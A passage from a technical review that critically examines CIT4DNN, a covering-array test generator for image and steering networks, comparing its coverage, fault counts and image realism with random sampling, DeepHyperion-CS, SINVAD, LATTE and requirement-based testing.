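| Udacity | 23 | 26,000 tests, 65 s | 99,400 tests, 455 s | 26,100 tests, 312 s | 733 million points, 72,500 valid, 97% coverage |

For ordinary inputs, random sampling needs 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN and takes 7 to 9.5 times as long. Most of this extra effort goes into covering the last few combinations. Each combination has a probability of about 1/8,000 of appearing in a random test, so a random set as large as CIT4DNN's would cover about 84% of them on MNIST and 98% on SVHN, where the array is larger.

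The gap is much wider for rare inputs. CIT4DNN finishes in 64 to 481 seconds, while random sampling times out on every dataset after reaching between 85% and 97% coverage. The paper's introduction claims that CIT4DNN needs six orders of magnitude fewer tests. In the table, random sampling drew about 18,000 times as many points on SVHN and 110,000 times as many on TaxiNet, which is a difference of four to five orders of magnitude.

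Even these ratios mostly reflect how many invalid points random sampling discards, and a better baseline would produce none. Because the latent distribution is the same in every direction, a tester can get only valid points by picking a random direction and then drawing a distance from the target part of the Chi distribution. Dola and colleagues did not test this alternative, but their figures give an idea of how it would do. Random sampling found 1.8 to 11 times as many valid points as CIT4DNN used and still missed 3–15% of the combinations. The covering array therefore still has an advantage, but it is far smaller than the headline ratio.

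The times also exclude training the VAE. Dola and colleagues do not say whether the times include building the arrays, which a tester can do in advance.

### Diversity in features that people chose

Full coverage of latent combinations does not guarantee variety that a person would notice. To measure such variety, Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a test generator that uses features chosen by people. They compared the two only on MNIST, the one image dataset whose inputs DeepHyperion-CS changes directly.

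The features come from Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, where three of the authors rated 630 MNIST images by hand and looked for measurements that matched their ratings:

- Luminosity counts the bright pixels. Its correlation with the ratings of stroke boldness was 0.67.
- Moves adds up the distances between consecutive sections of a digit. Its correlation with the ratings of how broken the stroke looked was 0.90.
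- Orientation is the slope of a line fitted to the digit's pixels. Its correlation with the ratings of rotation was only 0.43.

They dropped a fourth feature, smoothness, because the raters often disagreed about it and no measurement matched their ratings.

Any two features form a map, which is a grid where each cell covers a range of values for each feature. DeepHyperion fills the grid by repeatedly taking an image from a filled cell, slightly altering the curves that make up the digit, and finding the cell where the new image belongs. It keeps the new image if that cell is empty or if the new image is closer to being misclassified than the one already there. In *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues refined this into DeepHyperion-CS, which more often starts from images whose altered copies were kept before.

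Dola and colleagues placed both tools' images on these maps and used two metrics. The first is the number of filled cells. The second, coverage sparseness, measures how widely the filled cells F are spread:

CS = (1/|F|) · Σ_{i ∈ F} max_{j ∈ F} dist(i, j)

For each filled cell, this takes the distance in grid steps to the farthest other filled cell, and then averages the results.

In each of the experiment's ten runs, DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour, while CIT4DNN took less than two minutes to generate both its ordinary and its rare tests. The rare tests scored higher than the ordinary ones on both metrics, and the two sets together scored higher than either set alone or DeepHyperion-CS. All these differences were statistically significant.

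This evidence is useful because the features do not come from the VAE, but it has some weaknesses. Adding the rare tests to the ordinary ones roughly doubles the number of tests and can never reduce the number of filled cells. DeepHyperion-CS had an hour for all ten digits, whereas in its original evaluation it had an hour for the digit 5 alone. Neither metric measures whether an image is still a legible digit, so a broken or smeared one can fill a cell that no proper digit reaches, a problem that matters most for the rare tests.

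Dola and colleagues also varied t and the number of intervals in CIT4DNN. Raising t from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 increased both metrics for every pair of features. Going from 4 intervals to 8, 16 and then 20 increased the number of filled cells in all nine comparisons and sparseness in seven. They conclude that raising t adds more diversity than using more intervals.

Both changes also make the test set much larger. With 20 intervals, 2-way coverage required between 528 and 832 tests depending on the dataset, while 3-way coverage of MNIST required 14,658. With t = 3, the minimum number of rows is 64 for 4 intervals and 8,000 for 20. More images tend to fill more cells however a tester chooses them. Because the experiment did not include random sets of the same sizes, it cannot separate the benefit of covering combinations from that of running more tests.

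## What faults did the tests reveal, and are they real?

CIT4DNN's images have no labels, so a tester cannot check a network's output against a correct answer. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) instead use a differential oracle similar to DeepXplore's. They run two networks trained for the same task and count a fault when the two disagree. For classifiers f and g, an image x reveals a fault if

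f(x) ≠ g(x)

The networks for TaxiNet and Udacity output angles, and two such outputs are almost never identical. A fault there requires opposite signs and a gap of more than 5% of R, the output range of the test data:

f(x) · g(x) < 0 and |f(x) − g(x)| > 0.05 R

On Udacity, one network must therefore steer left and the other right. If both steer left, one gently and one sharply, the test passes.

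| Dataset | Networks | Parameters | Performance on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 69,000 and 108,000 | 99.05% and 98.53% correct |
| Fashion-MNIST | two custom networks | 1.6 and 3.3 million | 93.58% and 92.26% correct |
| SVHN | ALL-CNN-A, ALL-CNN-B | 1.2 and 1.3 million | 96% and 95.67% correct |
| TaxiNet | Taxi1 and an extended version of it | 650 and 794 | mean squared error 63.31 and 37.79 |
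| Udacity | Dave-2, Epoch | 2.8 and 104.9 million | mean squared error 0.014 and 0.016 |

### Do rarer inputs cause more faults?

Dola and colleagues generated tests for five target densities and counted the faults in each set, averaging over ten repetitions. Because the sets differ in size, the table gives faults as a share of tests instead of the reported counts.

| Dataset | [0, 0.99] | [0.49, 0.99] | [0.94, 0.99] | [0.99, 0.9999] | [0.9999, 0.999999] |
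|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 24.3% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.2% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

CIT4DNN concludes that the fault rate rises as inputs become less probable. The effect is strong on MNIST, where the rate nearly quadruples from the most probable inputs tested to the least probable. The rate rises by about a third on SVHN and TaxiNet and by a tenth on Fashion-MNIST, but it does not rise on Udacity.

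Udacity's fault count stayed flat, which the paper suggests is because its test sets did not grow. But the SVHN test sets did not grow either, and their faults increased by 32%, so that can't be the reason. Udacity's oracle may be part of the explanation, because it doesn't count disagreements in which both networks steer the same way.

Chance variation between test sets does not explain the increases, as the standard deviation of the fault counts was at most 45. However, the study used one pair of networks and one VAE for each dataset, so the repetitions don't show whether a different pair would produce the same trend.

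### The comparison with SINVAD

Dola and colleagues also compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, an earlier generator that searches a VAE's latent space for images that are hard for a network to classify. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes one version of the search, which encodes a real image, adds random changes to the code, and uses a genetic algorithm to find the smallest change that makes the network assign a different class.

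For this comparison, Dola and colleagues used SINVAD's differential-testing procedure and the networks that came with its code. SINVAD handles only classifiers, so they ran it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Each method ran until it reached full 3-way coverage or five hours had passed. SINVAD timed out every time, while CIT4DNN finished within 15 minutes without a graphics processor.

For ordinary inputs, CIT4DNN reached about five times SINVAD's coverage and found more faults on two of the three datasets. On the third, MNIST, SINVAD found 842 faults and CIT4DNN found 671. Dola and colleagues then shuffled the columns of the covering array to get a second test from each row, which raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339 in 50 seconds.

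Doubling the number of tests doubled the number of faults, and the paper reports that the number of faults detected generally grows linearly with the number of tests per row. Each failing image counts as a fault, and one weakness in a network can make hundreds of images fail, so a larger count may reflect more tests rather than more weaknesses.

For rare inputs, with a target density of [0.99, 0.9999], CIT4DNN had more than 50 times SINVAD's coverage and found more than 50 times as many faults on every dataset. SINVAD was not designed to target rare inputs, so these ratios mainly show how rarely its search produces them.

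The paper's introduction gives different multiples: 9 times the coverage and 6.5 times the faults for ordinary inputs, and 107 times the coverage and 111 times the faults for rare ones. It also reports that CIT4DNN ran 90 times faster, whereas the results section gives more than 140 times. The introduction's figures may be averages over datasets, but it does not state this. The 6.5 figure cannot apply to MNIST, where SINVAD found more faults until CIT4DNN ran a second set of tests.

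### Is a disagreement an error?

If an image has exactly one correct label and two networks disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. The rate at which two networks disagree on real test images therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit is 2.4% for the MNIST pair (0.95% + 1.47%), 14.2% for Fashion-MNIST and 8.3% for SVHN.

Even on the ordinary generated tests, the networks disagreed 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as these limits allow. The disagreement rates were 5.2% for MNIST, 24.4% for Fashion-MNIST and 18.6% for SVHN.

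Most of this excess must come from differences between the VAE's images and real ones, rather than from the rarity of the tests. The [0, 0.99] tests cover the bulk of the latent distribution, and because all intervals have the same probability, the tests should be spread much like random draws. If the VAE reproduced the data perfectly, random draws would resemble the real test images, and the networks would disagree about equally often on both.

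Some of these differences could produce fair tests, such as legible digits in a style rare in the dataset. Others could produce blurred images or images halfway between two classes. The latent distribution has no gaps, so some points between the fours and the nines decode to something in between, and two networks can disagree about such an image without either being wrong.

Kang and colleagues show that a VAE's own imperfections can cause classification errors. They shrank real test images to 32 × 32 pixels, passed them through two VAEs and gave the reconstructions to a ten-class classifier. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% on reconstructions from a large modern VAE and 32.6% on those from a simple one. The classifier was the same throughout, so the extra errors came from the reconstruction.

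They also found that VAEs with very few latent dimensions can change what an unusual image shows. Several of their VAEs turned a real seven into a three, a four or a nine. They advise against using fewer than ten dimensions, and CIT4DNN's MNIST VAE has nine informative ones. It is more advanced than their VAEs and may lose less of the image, but the problem affects unusual digits, which rare tests are supposed to contain.

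The differential oracle also misses errors, because a test passes when both networks give the same wrong answer. This is likely to happen often with networks like LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which have similar designs and were trained on the same data. The published rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a network errs.

### How realistic are the tests?

Dola and colleagues measured realism in three ways, each of which uses a network trained on photographs to turn images into lists of features:

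- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and spread of the features in two sets of images, and lower is better.
- Density measures how often generated images fall close to real ones.
- Coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of combinations, is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby.

CIT4DNN first used FID and Coverage to choose among three types of VAE. The best, a Two-Stage VAE, had a Coverage of 0.75 on MNIST, 0.57 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.77 on SVHN, 0.90 on TaxiNet and 0.27 on Udacity. The Udacity score means that nearly three quarters of the real images had no generated image close to them.

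The CIT4DNN paper then compared its tests with random samples from the same VAE, using 500 images at a time and repeating the comparison 100 times. All three metrics were similar for both. The paper also checked the random samples for visual flaws and compared examples of CIT4DNN's tests with them.

CIT4DNN concludes that the tests are as realistic as anything the VAE can generate. This rules out the covering array picking unusually bad images, but it leaves open how good the VAE's images are. On the three classification datasets, FID and the fault rate rise in the same order: 43 and 5.2% for MNIST, 62 and 18.6% for SVHN, and 92 and 24.4% for Fashion-MNIST. Poor images could cause this pattern, but the networks' error rates on real images also rise in that order, so the difficulty of the datasets might explain it instead.

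The larger gap is that the realism experiment used only the target density [0, 0.99], so it provides no evidence about whether the rare tests, where the fault rate rises, are realistic. Dola and colleagues expect points too far from the centre to decode to images unlike the training data, and they leave it to future work to determine the limit.

On MNIST, only a fairly large drop in image quality would explain the whole trend. If the two networks disagreed on half of all unclear images and 5.2% of clear ones, about a third of the rarest tests would have to be unclear to raise the disagreement rate to 19.6%.

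### What people see in generated tests

No published study has asked people outside the team to label CIT4DNN's images, but several have done so for similar generators. Kang and colleagues recruited about 300 people for each of two datasets, MNIST and its counterpart for letters. They altered each of 100 real images per dataset separately with SINVAD and with two adversarial attacks that change pixels directly, aiming each time for an image on the border between two classes. Participants rated how much each image resembled each class, from one to five.

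SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four versions, including the original, in 55% of digit cases and 58% of letter cases. Kang and colleagues count this as a success, because a method that only adds noise would fool the network while leaving the digit clear to people. But it is a concern for a differential oracle, because if people cannot tell whether a digit is a four or a nine, it has no single correct label.

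They also added the two ratings together to check that the images were still acceptable. SINVAD's digits averaged 6.12 and real ones 6.24, which was not a statistically significant difference. The sum can show that an image looks like neither class, but not whether it is clear or ambiguous. A perfect seven might score five for seven and one for nine, while a shape halfway between them might score three for each, so both would total six.

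CIT4DNN probably produces a smaller share of ambiguous images than SINVAD, because SINVAD looks for borderline images on purpose and CIT4DNN does not. But ambiguous images are likely to be overrepresented among the faults, because the oracle selects images on which two networks disagree, and ambiguous images are more likely than clear ones to cause a disagreement. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) also cites an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. That finding would apply most to MNIST, where both networks are about 99% accurate.

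Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured what happens to validity as images move towards the centre of a latent space. Their generator is StyleGAN2, which learns by competing against a network that tries to spot fakes. They moved each latent code w towards the average code w̄ according to

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where a smaller ψ brings the code closer to the average. They then searched for images that changed the prediction of a classifier. Two assessors judged whether each resulting image was still a valid example of its original class.

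On MNIST, 44% of the images were valid without the shift and 80% with it (ψ = 0.6). On CIFAR-10, validity rose from 52% to 68%. On Fashion-MNIST, it was already 92% without the shift and could hardly improve. The shift also made the MNIST images less varied. CIT4DNN's rarest tests lie in the opposite direction, far from the centre, which is a reason to expect fewer of them to be valid. The comparison is indirect because the generator is different and the search targeted class borders, and each percentage comes from only 25 images.

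Checking that an image looks valid does not establish its label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* therefore compared automatic checks with human judgements on both validity and label preservation. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) went further by recruiting 364 people and having two of them assess each image, either naming its class or marking it as invalid. This design would suit CIT4DNN because a class named by both assessors could serve as the missing label and show which network was wrong.

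### More disagreements with LATTE

Duan and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD and their own method, LATTE, which moves a real image's code partway towards that of an image from another class. Each method generated 10,000 images, and two networks judged each image. The table gives the average number of disagreements.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
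| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

With equal numbers of images, CIT4DNN found 2.7 to 4 times as many disagreements as SINVAD, which supports the earlier comparison. LATTE found 1.8 to 3.8 times as many as CIT4DNN. Its disagreements also covered more pairs of classes, even when Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of disagreements from each method. This suggests that LATTE isn't just finding the same confusion repeatedly.

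Duan and colleagues point out that the results compare complete pipelines. LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, which replaces each latent code with the nearest entries in a learned codebook. In their tests, the VQ-VAE produced more realistic images than a plain VAE. They do not state the target density they used for CIT4DNN. CIT4DNN's rates on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN in their tests match those that Dola and colleagues reported for the rarest range, but its 7.2% on MNIST is far below the 19.6% that Dola and colleagues reported for that range.

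LATTE's high counts also make ambiguity a greater concern. On SVHN, two networks with about 96% accuracy disagreed on half of LATTE's images. By default, LATTE moves three tenths of the way from one image to another, and longer moves produce more disagreements. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing*, which describes a similar method by the same team, acknowledges that mixing classes can produce ambiguous images. Duan and colleagues found that LATTE's images drift further from the originals as the move gets longer, though they describe the drift as low at the default setting. They compared it with the drift of other methods only in their single-network experiments, where they do not treat a changed prediction as a definite error.

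### Replacing disagreement with stated expectations

Another approach is to specify in advance what the network should do. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) change one latent feature of an image at a time and use a vision-language model to classify that feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If changing the eyebrows sharply changes the score of a network that detects glasses, the network fails the test. This oracle needs only one network, but it requires latent coordinates that control separate features.

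*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, including Dola and Dwyer, 2025) uses written requirements instead. Each requirement has a precondition describing the image and a postcondition describing the permitted output. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate.

The method first labels the training images with terms from the requirements. It then selects the images that satisfy a precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a large text-to-image model. The fine-tuned model generates new images for that precondition, and a short program checks the network's output against the postcondition.

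Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving, using 1,000 images per requirement in each of ten runs. Of the generated images, 91.9% matched their precondition, according to classifiers trained to recognise its terms. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, with a false-positive rate below 11.5%.

That rate is a share of all tests, not of the failures. Mozumder and colleagues estimated it as (1 − m)(1 − p), where m is the share of sampled failures that met the precondition and p is the share of tests that passed. They examined 30 failures for each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90%.

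One requirement was to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. All 30 sampled failures showed a vehicle within that distance, so all were false alarms, yet the formula gives a false-positive rate of only 11.3%. After the authors retrained the image generator on a stricter selection of images, one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false alarm.

Another requirement was that the network should slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network failed this requirement very often. The images did show red lights, but many were far down the road, and the authors suggest adding a distance limit to the requirement. A written requirement can also be wrong, but a tester can read and correct it.

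The digit requirements also test rare combinations, since each covers a pairing of digit and trait found in less than 1% of the dataset. The network passed about 97% of the tests for five of the six requirements but failed more often on very thick sevens. CIT4DNN found 19.6% disagreement on its rarest digits, but the two figures are not directly comparable because this network was stronger, with 99.49% accuracy, and the images came from a different generator. Still, the results suggest that legible digits with rare traits need not be especially hard to classify.

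A requirement can also expose mistakes that several networks share. In a case study on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Mozumder and colleagues tested three classifiers on generated images of animals. One requirement was that anything with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs be labelled as some kind of bird. All three classifiers failed on some of the images. A differential oracle would have missed any of these failures in which all three gave the same wrong label.
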